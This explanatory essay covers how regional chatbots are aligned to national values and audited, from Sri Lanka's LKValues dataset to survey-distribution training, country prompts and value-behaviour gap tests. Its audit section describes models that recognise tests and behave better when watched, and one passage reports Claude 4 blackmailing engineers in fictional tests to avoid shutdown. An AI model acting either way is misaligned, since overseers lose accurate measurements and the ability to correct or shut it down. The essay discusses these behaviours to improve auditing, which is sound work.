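Sri Lanka has no official list of national values, so Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues used a survey to make one in *LKValues* (2026). They took questions from international questionnaires, including the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, work, family and politics. They also asked seven chatbots which Sri Lankan values those questionnaires missed, and added 15 values. The survey, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, had 41 main questions about 51 candidate values. It ran online for 30 days and drew 205 valid responses, short of the 385 they wanted.

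The researchers kept the 40 values that more than 50% of respondents endorsed. Respect for elders had 97% support, accountability 92% and authority 66%. They dropped 11 values, including peace (32%), democracy (11%) and anti-corruption (8%).

Taken literally, the scores mean that only 16 of about 200 people cared about fighting corruption, which is hard to believe. In 2022 mass protests over economic collapse and corruption drove Sri Lanka's president from office, and two years later voters elected a candidate who had campaigned against corruption. Muthugala and colleagues caution that low scores may reflect how they asked the questions. In pilot work, many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it when the question described a situation. Even so, the team applied the threshold as if every score measured what people value. They should have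 rechecked the corruption question before using such a surprising result to set the target.

A sample of 205 people is also too small to apply the 50% line precisely. Justice, equality, belonging and spirituality made the list and community, wealth and social standing did not, but all seven fall within the usual 95% margin of error of the line. The values on the list aren't ranked by the size of their majorities, so justice at 53% has the same status as respect for elders at 97%. The clerk therefore can't use the list to decide whether accountability outweighs respect for his supervisor.

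The researchers then built the training data:

1. They collected about 73,000 English-language Sri Lankan news reports from 2009 to 2023.
2. GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, labelled each report with one main value or none, which left 46,717 labelled reports.
3. The same model turned these into about 150,000 scenarios. Each has a one-sentence situation, a value, and a short explanation of how the situation supports the value.
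4. Google Translate produced Sinhala versions, with a fixed glossary for the names of values.
5. The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on 120,000 scenarios in each language, mixed with 50,000 general Sinhala examples.

The keyword list that guided the labelling still has entries for eight of the 11 rejected values, and it puts "bribery rejection" and "whistleblowing" under accountability. So the clerk's subject probably appears in the training data, although the survey result would have excluded it.

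A bigger problem is that every scenario supports its value. In one, a university enforces court orders and brings in the police to deal with a student siege, and the explanation approvingly presents this as an example of authority. Someone else might have used the same event to discuss the right to protest. Each example names the value, so the model only has to explain it and never has to choose between values. It could learn from one scenario that investigating officials supports accountability and from another that obeying them supports authority, without learning what to do when the two conflict. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that their data leaves out such conflicts.

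The researchers also gave GPT-5-Mini a lot of discretion. They instructed it to act as a Sri Lankan cultural expert and discard content that promoted "anti-Sri Lankan morals", so what counted as such morals depended on an American model. Three Sri Lankan annotators labelled a sample of 100 reports and agreed strongly with each other, but their agreement doesn't show how often the model's labels matched theirs. The researchers had compared eight models for the job, but their published figures measure the share of replies their software could read, not the share of correct labels.

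The test for the trained models had 1,000 questions, each with two statements, A and B. The model had to choose whether A, B, both or neither was justifiable. Some models were trained by updating all their weights. Others were trained with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Sinhala | Invalid replies |
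|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, before training | 72.9% | 49.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights trained | 92.5% | 80.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 73.9% | 84.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, before training | 72.6% | 56.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 73.6% | 73.5% | 1.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, before training | 81.3% | 65.5% | 0.1% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73.0% | 40.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no extra training | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0% |

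Some of these gains have little to do with values. Invalid replies seem to count as wrong. If so, the 9B Qwen model got 74.8% of its valid replies right before training and 74.5% after, and its whole improvement could come from learning to reply in the required format. The fully trained 4B model improved by the same measure, from 74.6% to 86.3%. But the researchers didn't report a version trained only on the general Sinhala examples, so we can't tell how much the value scenarios added.

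Google's Gemma did best without any of this training, which suggests that the questions test ordinary moral sense and fluency in Sinhala more than anything particular to Sri Lanka. One question is about how to deal peacefully with a colleague who spreads false rumours, and the choice is between spreading a rumour in return and talking to him calmly. Muthugala and colleagues say they were testing whether models can apply widely shared values in Sri Lankan settings, not whether the models know values unique to the country.

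The training data and prompts also represent less of the population than the survey did. Tamil speakers could answer the survey in their own language, but there is no Tamil training data or test. The "Sri Lankan" version of the test prompt contained an instruction to follow "Sinhalese Buddhist customs", although about three in ten Sri Lankans aren't Buddhist.

KorNAT, which Jiyoung Lee and colleagues released in 2024, kept more of what people said by recording the share who gave each answer. They surveyed 6,174 South Koreans, using 4,000 questions about social issues. A model's score on each question is the share of people who gave the same answer, so agreeing with a 45% plurality earns 0.45 and agreeing with a 90% majority earns 0.9. But KorNAT is a test rather than a training set, and a model that always gave the most popular answer would get the highest possible score.

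### Matching the share who chose each answer

A developer who wants to keep the less popular answers can train on the shares themselves. The prompt gives the model a country, a question and a list of lettered options. The training program reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter and compares it with the share of people who chose that option. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

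$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$, and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it. The loss is zero when they match on every option. Suppose a survey asks what an employee should do about a supervisor who takes bribes:

| Option | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report him | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| Speak to him privately | 30% | 15% | 1% |
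| Say nothing | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Loss | | 0.25 | 1.28 |

Each training step moves the model's score for an option in proportion to $p_i - q_i$. For Model 1, this difference is −0.30 for reporting and +0.15 for each of the other options. Training on the majority's answer alone would push the probability of reporting towards 100%.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, chose this formula because it penalises a model heavily for missing an answer that many people give. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) swaps $p$ and $q$. A model that gave "report him" a probability of 100% would then have a loss of only 0.69, compared with an infinite loss under the original formula. The choice of formula therefore affects how well training protects minority views.

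This kind of training improves predictions. On one set of American polls, Suh and colleagues measured the average distance between a large Llama model's predictions and real opinion in 22 social groups. The distance was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after training. A fresh sample of real people would have been much closer, at about 0.031.

It is less clear how much a model learns about any particular country. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on the share of World Values Survey respondents who chose each answer, then tested them on unseen countries or questions. Training raised one Llama model's similarity score from 0.61 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model still scored 0.79 when the researchers replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one,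 so most of the gain came from learning how people in general answer surveys.

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the same survey but argue that a country is too coarse a unit. They describe each respondent by 11 characteristics, including country, age, religion, income and occupation. If people with identical profiles disagreed on a question, the researchers discarded their answers to it. This left 56,152 examples from ten countries on 16 questions. The model reasons about how the profile relates to the question, weighs the options and picks one. It earns a reward for the exact answer, with no partial credit for close ones, and a small reward for using the right format.

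The researchers call the remaining examples "high-consensus", but only about a third of the original samples shared a profile with another, so each of the rest reflects only one person's answers.

Their 8-billion-parameter model predicted 48.6% of answers correctly for new profiles, about the same as GPT-4o (48.5%) and better than DeepSeek-V3.2 (45.1%). It also came closest to the overall spread of answers, with a distance of 0.132 against GPT-4o's 0.142. On eight countries absent from its training data, it beat the original model by 5.3 percentage points. In a comparison using a smaller model, discarding disagreement gave 47.9% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for keeping it. That test probably favoured discarding it, because the researchers had also removed disagreement from the test data.

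Rewarding a model only for exact matches favors ignoring minority answers. If people with the clerk's profile split 50%, 30% and 20% across three answers, a model that always gives the most common one, "report him", matches a respondent half the time. A model that gives each answer as often as people do matches only 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$).

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured this loss of variety in models trained on the World Values Survey. The most accurate model predicted 57.9% of individual answers, up from 49.7% before training. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%. But the model's answers had only half the spread of real ones, measured by standard deviation, and the figure for Nigeria was 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for Western countries. Making the model choose its words more randomly hardly changed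 this. Designing the reward around the distribution of answers didn't help either, as a smaller model trained that way kept only 21% of the spread.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Prompting costs much less than training, but the results depend on the wording. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four commercial and open models, in 13 language-country pairs. They asked each question in four ways: in the local language alone, after the user said "I am from Kenya" (for example), with an instruction to answer as if from Kenya, and as a prediction of how someone from Kenya would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt moved the model to the real answers, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The largest possible distance is 1.

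| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, but even GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of its original gap. Some gap is unavoidable, since a model's single answer can't match the range of answers in a population. Writing in the local language had almost no effect, and made three of the four models slightly worse.

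The models predicted large, well-known differences better than small ones. They improved most on questions about religion, and did well on countries such as Jordan and Egypt. They improved little on Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for those three were further from the real answers than its ordinary replies. Questions about trust in institutions, fair elections and accountability for corruption were also difficult. GPT-5.4, for example, overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China reported.

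Models built for a region didn't do better. When asked to predict opinion in three Arab countries, Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from real opinion, by 0.022 on average, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.114 closer. A regional project may therefore get better forecasts of its own population from a foreign model.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single prompt with four personas based on World Values Survey data. Three represent young, middle-aged and older people in a country, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. Suppose the clerk can only report his supervisor or keep quiet. The method measures how strongly the model leans towards reporting under each persona, say 1.2, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4, and averages them to get 0.5. If the model's usual lean is 1.6, using the average instead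 lowers its chance of recommending a report from 83% to 62%.

The idea behind the method is to trust this correction less when the personas disagree. If each persona's lean is the country's true lean plus random error, the best fraction of the correction to apply is

$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + \tau^2/N}$$

where $\Delta$ is the correction the country really needs, $\tau^2$ is the variance among personas and $N$ is their number. With four personas and a needed correction of 1, the fraction is 80% when the variance is 1 and 50% when it is 4. Nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, so the researchers use a substitute. They search for a small refinement beyond the panel's average, and keep less of it when two separate searches disagree. A running average of earlier decisions for the same country then adjusts the result.

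They tested this on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, in 20 countries. The method brought six of seven models 10% to 24% closer to people's recorded preferences, and the smallest model 3% closer. The panel and the running average produced most of the improvement. Removing the refinement made the results slightly better on all seven models, so there is little evidence that measuring disagreement helped. The country also mattered less than the method's name suggests. Giving a 7-billion-parameter model the wrong country's profile increased its error by at most 0.003, compared with a total improvement of at least 0.067.

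### Cost, stereotypes and stability

A country prompt adds only a sentence. The panel needs ten readings of each two-option question, because it runs four personas and an ordinary prompt with the options in both orders. It also needs the model's score for each option, which some commercial services don't provide. Matching shares requires a model that the developer can train, but the survey data may already exist. LKValues required both new survey data and training. A new survey was hard to avoid because Sri Lanka wasn't among the 66 or so countries and territories in the latest round of the World Values Survey.

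All of these methods can produce stereotypes. A prompt that names a country leads the model to use whatever it has learned about that country, which helps most on religion and least on institutions. LKValues gives a model 150,000 examples of Sri Lankans upholding their values and none of Sri Lankans disagreeing about them. Training on the share of respondents who chose each answer includes the disagreement in the target, but it can't represent people the survey missed.

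Training also lasts longer than a prompt, which a user or another company can remove, but Aya's results show that it doesn't work equally well on every model. The panel has an unusual weakness: because of the running average, its answer depends on what people asked earlier. By the 310th question in the test, earlier decisions had 93% of the weight, so two clerks with the same problem could get different advice depending on when they asked.

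### From predicting answers to giving advice

Nearly all these results come from multiple-choice questions, but the clerk wants a conversation. Even people's general survey answers are a weak guide to their priorities in a particular case. Models' results also differ between kinds of answers. The Aya model that did so badly on the Sri Lankan test wrote the best English explanations of Sri Lankan values of any model tested. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) made 12 comparisons between models before and after instruction tuning. Questionnaire scores for helpful and caring traits rose in 11 of them, but when the researchers measured the same traits from the probabilities the models gave to text, scores rose in seven and fell in five.

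Some training on survey answers does carry over to other judgments. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to give one value at a time the lowest rating on survey-style questions. When the models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all three moved on average towards the verdict expected of someone who cares less about that value. The effect was much larger in some models than others, and training against conformity failed in all three. That failure would matter to the clerk, whose problem is partly about going along with his office.

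Adding concrete situations to survey data may help. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on the World Values Survey alone could make models portray different cultures as more alike and interfere with the models' factual knowledge. Adding short stories about social norms made the portrayals more distinct. For the clerk, useful examples would describe an employee torn between loyalty and honesty and include differing answers from Sri Lankans.

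The wording of the training prompt may also affect what carries over to other prompts. Cao and colleagues asked their models how someone from a given country would answer, and a model can become very good at that without changing the advice it gives users. Nie and colleagues asked the model what motivated its own actions, which is closer to asking for its view but still not close to asking it to advise a frightened employee.

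Even with a perfect forecast, someone would still have to choose a rule for turning divided opinion into advice for the clerk. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that a high score on their test doesn't make a model morally correct. Dao-Sy and colleagues go further and say that nobody should use their method to drive decisions about individuals in health care, education, hiring, religion or family matters, which are among the subjects people are most likely to bring to a national chatbot.

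A forecast can still improve advice that is based on something else. The model could follow a charter that opposes bribery, explain how to contact Sri Lanka's bribery commission, and use survey evidence to warn the clerk how his colleagues might react. The warning has to be accurate, because a clerk who wrongly believes that his whole office would turn against him may decide to say nothing. Accountability for corruption is one of the subjects on which Wedgwood and colleagues found models weak.

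## Measuring whether the model behaves as the target says

A charter that opposes bribery helps the clerk only if the model follows it when he asks for advice, and only testing can show whether it does.

Suppose another country's charter says that sons and daughters should share the care of ageing parents equally. The builders ask the finished model whether it agrees, and it answers yes. A man then asks how he and his sister should look after their father, and the model suggests that she visit every day while he pays for a cleaner. Later he gives the model access to the family calendar and asks it to plan the month, and it assigns his sister most of the shifts.

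### Three gaps

People in this country may not live up to the clause either. Perhaps 80% tell a survey that siblings should share the work, while daughters do two-thirds of it. People's words and conduct can differ in either direction. In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. Before anyone can measure how well the model succeeds, its builders have to decide whether it should match what people say or what people do. The charter's clause on care follows what people say.

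The model's stated values can also differ from the target's, for instance if its answers include the claim that daughters make better carers. Or its stated values may match the target's while its advice or actions go against them, as happened with the brother and sister. The value-behaviour gap is the difference between the values shown in the model's advice and actions and those in the target or the model's own statements. A questionnaire can't detect this gap because it records only stated values, and it may not record even those reliably.

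### Questionnaires

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a popular online quiz of 62 political statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most earlier studies that gave this quiz to models forced them to pick an answer. When not forced to, even the most compliant of the ten models tested failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, usually saying that an AI has no opinions.

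Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten versions of the prompt, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. When it could write freely, for example in a blog post, it mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the quiz. A second model did the same on 23 statements. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement, so the format seems to have shifted the answers in one direction, and averaging over more versions of the quiz wouldn't have corrected that.

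Those models are long out of date, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five larger ones. They asked the models 180 opinion questions, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for an answer's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the real answers of 15 countries. If a builder finds that a model's answers are 0.05 closer to those of the country it serves than to those of a neighbouring one, the difference may therefore come from the format of the questions.

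The researchers also tested whether results on a few topics predict results on the rest. They grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, then tried to recover the same groups using fewer dimensions. With only a few dimensions, the groupings were close to random for both people and models. So a model that matches its country on religion may not match it on family or work.

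Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have a preference when it may have none. Earlier research had suggested that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they required the model to favour one country or the other. When they added "no preference" as an option, the model chose it every time.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* still uses forced choices, ranking people, companies and countries by having models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 make thousands of pairwise choices. This can reveal slight preferences that matter in practice. A model that screens applicants for a single job has to pick someone, so a slight preference could decide who gets it. But a ranking made this way may not distinguish a strong preference from a consistent way of breaking ties.

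Questionnaires are still an easy way to find topics that need a closer look. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes that regulators put World Values Survey questions to models in a standard way and compare the answers with those of people in each country. The framework, which isn't fully working yet, would use several types of prompt, which should help show how much an answer depends on the wording.

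### Advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice about their family than to ask it to rate a moral issue from 1 to 10. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, therefore presented 55 World Values Survey items to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both as the original survey questions and as requests for advice. The survey questions included how justifiable homosexuality is, and the requests for advice included one from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out and whose parents want the father to condemn it.

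Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with Germany's, at 0.86. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. Pourdavood could compare 47 of the items with the averages of all 90 countries, and on 31 of them Claude's answer fell outside the range of those averages. On homosexuality, for example, Claude gave 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

Claude's answers could fall outside the range of national averages even if many people shared them. If 80% of people in every country answer 10 and the rest answer 5, every national average is 9, and a model that answers 10 is outside the range even though it agrees with most people. On questions with only two options, almost any consistent answer falls outside the range. On one item, about whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours, answers were scored 1 or 2 and national averages ran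 from 1.01 to 1.64. Claude answered 2, which was above every average, but an answer of 1 would also have been outside the range. Eight of the 55 items were about neighbours. A fairer test would compare the model's answer with the share of people in each country who gave it.

Other results are harder to explain this way. When asked about income equality on a scale from 1 to 10, Claude answered 2, while the lowest national average was 4.37. Landemore describes a 2026 investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and that some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. So the pattern probably isn't unique to Claude, although comparing single answers with averages would exaggerate it in any model.

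Pourdavood added a sentence to the requests for advice, stating which of 12 countries the user was writing from. A second copy of Claude rated the advice in each reply on the original survey scale. Naming a country moved the advice by an average of 0.108 standard deviations; researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. The advice changed in only a quarter of the comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards the country's real values. Only 3.5% of replies explicitly deferred to the user's culture or personal values. Claude was most direct about gender and family, where 80% of replies gave a clear recommendation, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

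Whether this is a fault depends on the target. Under a charter that treats equal care as a principle, the brother should get the same advice in Sweden and in Egypt, but a company that had promised advice suited to each country would have broken that promise. The prompt was only one sentence long, and a user who described local customs in detail might have got a different answer.

The study has other limits:

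- It tested Claude Sonnet 4 and, on the survey questions only, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both came out before Anthropic's current charter.
- Pourdavood chose items on which countries disagree most, so the results say little about everyday questions.
- The model judge came from the same family as the model it judged. One person checked 40 of its ratings and agreed closely, but he and the judge may share Western assumptions.
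- Each dilemma had only one wording.
- There was no version of Claude trained without a charter, so the study can't show that the charter caused the results.

When Claude's survey answers and its advice on the same items differ by one point, the difference might come from the judge rather than from a gap between what Claude professes and what it advises. The judge never scored advice above 9 on a ten-point scale, while Claude often gave 10 in the survey. To measure the gap, the same people should score both kinds of answer without knowing which model wrote them.

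### Actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared what models professed with the actions they chose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, and tested 56 values in each of the 132 combinations. The model first said how far it agreed with a value. Separately, it chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers used eight versions of each prompt and averaged the results. The distance between the two answers was

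$$D = |v - a|$$

where $v$ is the model's stated position and $a$ is the position its choices show, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model supports equal care at 0.9 but chooses the equal arrangement in only five of eight versions (0.625), the distance is 0.275.

Most distances for GPT-4o-mini were small. The most noticeable included those for "independent", "choosing own goals" and "moderate", and they varied by country. The distance for "choosing own goals" was the largest of all 56 values in the Philippines but small in the United States. A regional project that looked only at the average across countries would miss this variation.

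Across the seven models, chosen actions contradicted stated values in 14% to 19% of cases. The type of mismatch varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action against it 903 times, and rejected a value and then chose the action supporting it 203 times. GPT-3.5 did the first 36 times and the second 1,385 times.

The study's headline score, F1, makes the gap between models' words and choices look much larger than the share of mismatches does. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.18 out of 1, although its words and choices matched in 81% of cases. F1 ignores every case in which a model endorsed a value and also acted on it, and those were the majority. It can also change which model looks best, since GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches but GPT-4o-mini had the higher F1 score. An audit should report the share of mismatches and their direction.

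Some of the mismatches may come from the test itself. A language model wrote the actions, and people with relevant cultural backgrounds judged 88% of a sample of 90 to be correct. Other actions were too extreme to be a fair test. In one American example, a model that endorsed loyalty chose to criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, as many loyal people would, rather than show "unwavering support" every time.

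A model may also act differently from the description it chooses. The model that said it would share the care equally might still fill the calendar with the sister's name, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their forced choices may oversimplify real decisions. The cover-letter test by Khan and colleagues came closer to a real task by having models judge pairs of job applications that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Even there, the models' preferences shifted when the researchers asked for reasons first, or told the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

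Comparing models with people can show whether a gap between how a model thinks about disagreements and how it behaves is unusual. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) found that chatbots were more pluralist than people in how they thought about disagreements but about equally pluralist in behaviour. On some charged issues, including capital punishment, their behaviour was less pluralist than people's. A chatbot that describes several views fairly may therefore give a false impression of how it will act.

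Larger tests of behaviour mostly cover general safety. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, in categories such as honesty and non-manipulation, and checked its AI scoring against human judges. Models from every family were vulnerable to adversarial inputs (messages written to make a model misbehave). A regional project could use the same method, but it would have to write its own scenarios about matters such as the father's care.

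### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that recognises a test may give the answers the testers appear to want. Survey questions are especially easy to recognise. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15% to 44%, and in some refusals it wrote that the survey seemed to be meant for humans.

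Models can recognise less obvious tests too. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since, so auditors should expect them to be better at this now.

Suppose the care model recognises 80% of an auditor's questions as tests. It divides the work equally in all of those, but in only half of the others. Its test score is then 90%:

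$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, it divides the work equally in 55% of all real conversations. Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure.

A model can recognize tests of its actions as well as questionnaires, because a made-up family with an empty calendar can look as artificial as a survey. Auditors can make this less likely by using real requests, with the users' permission and their names removed. They can also report separately on replies in which the model mentions a possible test. If it behaves better in those replies, the overall score is probably too high. However, the model may also notice a test without mentioning it. The best check is to compare the test results with a sample of real conversations with the model.

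### An audit for a regional model

No independent test of whether Apertus follows its charter appears to be public. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026) is an outside evaluation, but it assesses the developers' published summary of their training data. The charter scores in the developers' technical reports come from their own tests.

An outsider could check whether Apertus follows its charter. The charter's preamble, printed in *Apertus* (2025), describes its principles as a way to turn abstract values into "concrete alignment criteria". Xu and colleagues released a copy of Apertus 1.5 from each stage of post-training, so an auditor could test the smaller model before and after it was trained on charter advice.

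Before seeing any results, the auditors should publish which replies would break each clause and what pass rate they require. Khan and colleagues recommend advance registration because it is easy to find a format that gives the desired answer. If residents can't agree on whether a reply breaks a clause, the drafters need to rewrite the clause.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) offers a starting point for how many questions to ask. It used a 75-clause charter based on public input in the United States and had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. GPT-5.2 then ranked the competing models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a random order each time. At 40 questions per clause, the 68-clause Apertus charter would need 2,720. But an audit needs a verdict on each answer rather than a ranking, and many of its questions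 should come from local people instead of a model.

Forty questions are also too few for the most important clauses. If a model passes 90% of 40 independent questions, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 400, it is about 3. Eight wordings of one question show how stable the answer is, but they don't count as eight independent questions.

The auditors would then test each important clause in three ways. For the care clause, they could do the following:

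| Test | What the model receives | What the auditors record |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A statement that sons and daughters owe equal care, with a neutral option and the order of the answers varied | How often it agrees |
| Advice | A request from a brother or sister for help dividing the work | The sister's share of the hours |
| Action | A calendar and an instruction to plan the month | The sister's share of the shifts |

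The sister may have good reasons to do more, such as living next door. To allow for this, the auditors would write each case in two versions, one with the sister next door and the brother in another city, and one with their places swapped. They would give the model each version in a separate conversation. If its answers depend only on the siblings' circumstances, the sister's average share across the pair will be 50%. Suppose the model agrees with the clause in 96% of the questionnaires but gives the sister 58% of the hours in its advice and 64% of the shifts in the calendar. It almost always states the target's value, but its behaviour gets further from that value as the task becomes more practical.

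Some cases should also put clauses in conflict. For example, the sister might want to do most of the caring, so equal shares would go against her wishes. The auditors would then have to ask residents what the charter requires.

The auditors should run these tests on the model in the form people use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) that behaviour depends on the model, on what surrounds it, such as instructions and tools, and on where people use it. In their experiment with three leading models, an instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but didn't change another's. The auditors should therefore test a ministry's chatbot both with and without the ministry's own instructions, in every language it offers. They should also put the same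 questions to a foreign model that wasn't trained on the charter. If that model does equally well, the results don't show that the charter made any difference.

Residents should grade a random sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For the care clause, the graders should include enough sons and daughters to compare their verdicts. Model judges could score the rest if they come from at least two developers and agree with the residents' grades. If men and women often disagree about which plans are fair, the report should give a separate figure for each group.

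Khan and colleagues also suggest giving a second team the same model and budget and asking it to try to reach the opposite conclusion with equally reasonable wordings and scoring rules. If the team succeeded on the care clause, the auditors would have to withdraw their verdict on that clause or limit it to the conditions they had tested. The auditors would publish most of the questions but withhold some so that the developers couldn't train the model on those before the next audit.

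## Why trained behaviour departs from the target, and what narrows the gap

Auditors can find that a model's advice departs from its charter, but developers need to know the cause before they can reliably correct the problem. Suppose residents write a charter clause requiring the model to "respect family ties and personal autonomy". A 24-year-old asks the model whether to accept a place at an engineering college in the capital or take over her parents' bakery, as they want her to. The residents wanted the model to help her weigh both claims, but it tells her to follow her own path. Several faults in training could produce that answer, and each needs a different repair.

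### Values from text prediction

The model may have learned to favour independence before anyone trained it on the charter. Pretraining makes some answers much more likely than others, and later training usually penalises large changes from the starting point. If "follow your dreams" starts out much more likely than "your parents need you", a modest reward for balance may not correct the difference.

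Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a difference between models that happens to match the two halves of the clause. They had ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with each other, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

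The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, and again when they trained new reward models on the two families with identical preference data. A project that picks a base model for its price may therefore also be picking one that leans slightly towards the college or the bakery. This lean is only relative, since even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. One-word answers are also very different from family advice.

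Pretraining may also matter most where later training has gaps. Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model use software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what pretraining text, including science fiction, had taught it about how AIs behave. The same could happen to a regional model that learned the clause from advice conversations. It might answer the daughter well but ignore her wishes when her parents ask it to draw up the bakery's staff rota.

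### The stage at which values settle

Bhatia and colleagues' study of small models suggests that supervised fine-tuning can change a model's positions very quickly. When they trained a Llama model on WildChat, its neutrality on immigration came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' positions much less. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differed mainly in length, tone and style, and rarely in position. If both answers tell the daughter to leave and differ only in politeness, training on the comparison can't teach a model to consider her parents.

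To test preference training on clearer data, the researchers built pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it, and marked the supportive answers as better. On immigration, a method that trains directly on the comparisons (DPO) raised one model's probability of a supportive answer by 0.53. A variant called SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO, which uses a separate reward model, didn't raise it at all. A model's values can therefore still change after fine-tuning. Even with one of the ordinary datasets, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

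These results need not conflict with the evidence that pretraining values last, because the studies varied different stages of training. Christian and colleagues varied the base model and held the preference data fixed, while Bhatia and colleagues compared fine-tuning datasets on the same base models. Both stages matter, but neither study shows which matters more. A project could find out by training two base models on each of two sets of examples, one that favours family duty and one that favours independence. If the bakery advice changed more with the base model than with the examples, pretraining would be the bigger cause. Saving copies of the models during training would also show when the advice changed.

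### Values from models that help with the training

Developers often use other models to write the example answers, and those answers can reflect those models' habits. Bhatia and colleagues classed 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. They think WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the cautious older model that wrote its replies. A regional project that used a foreign model to write a thousand answers about family businesses could train its own model to repeat the foreign model's usual advice.

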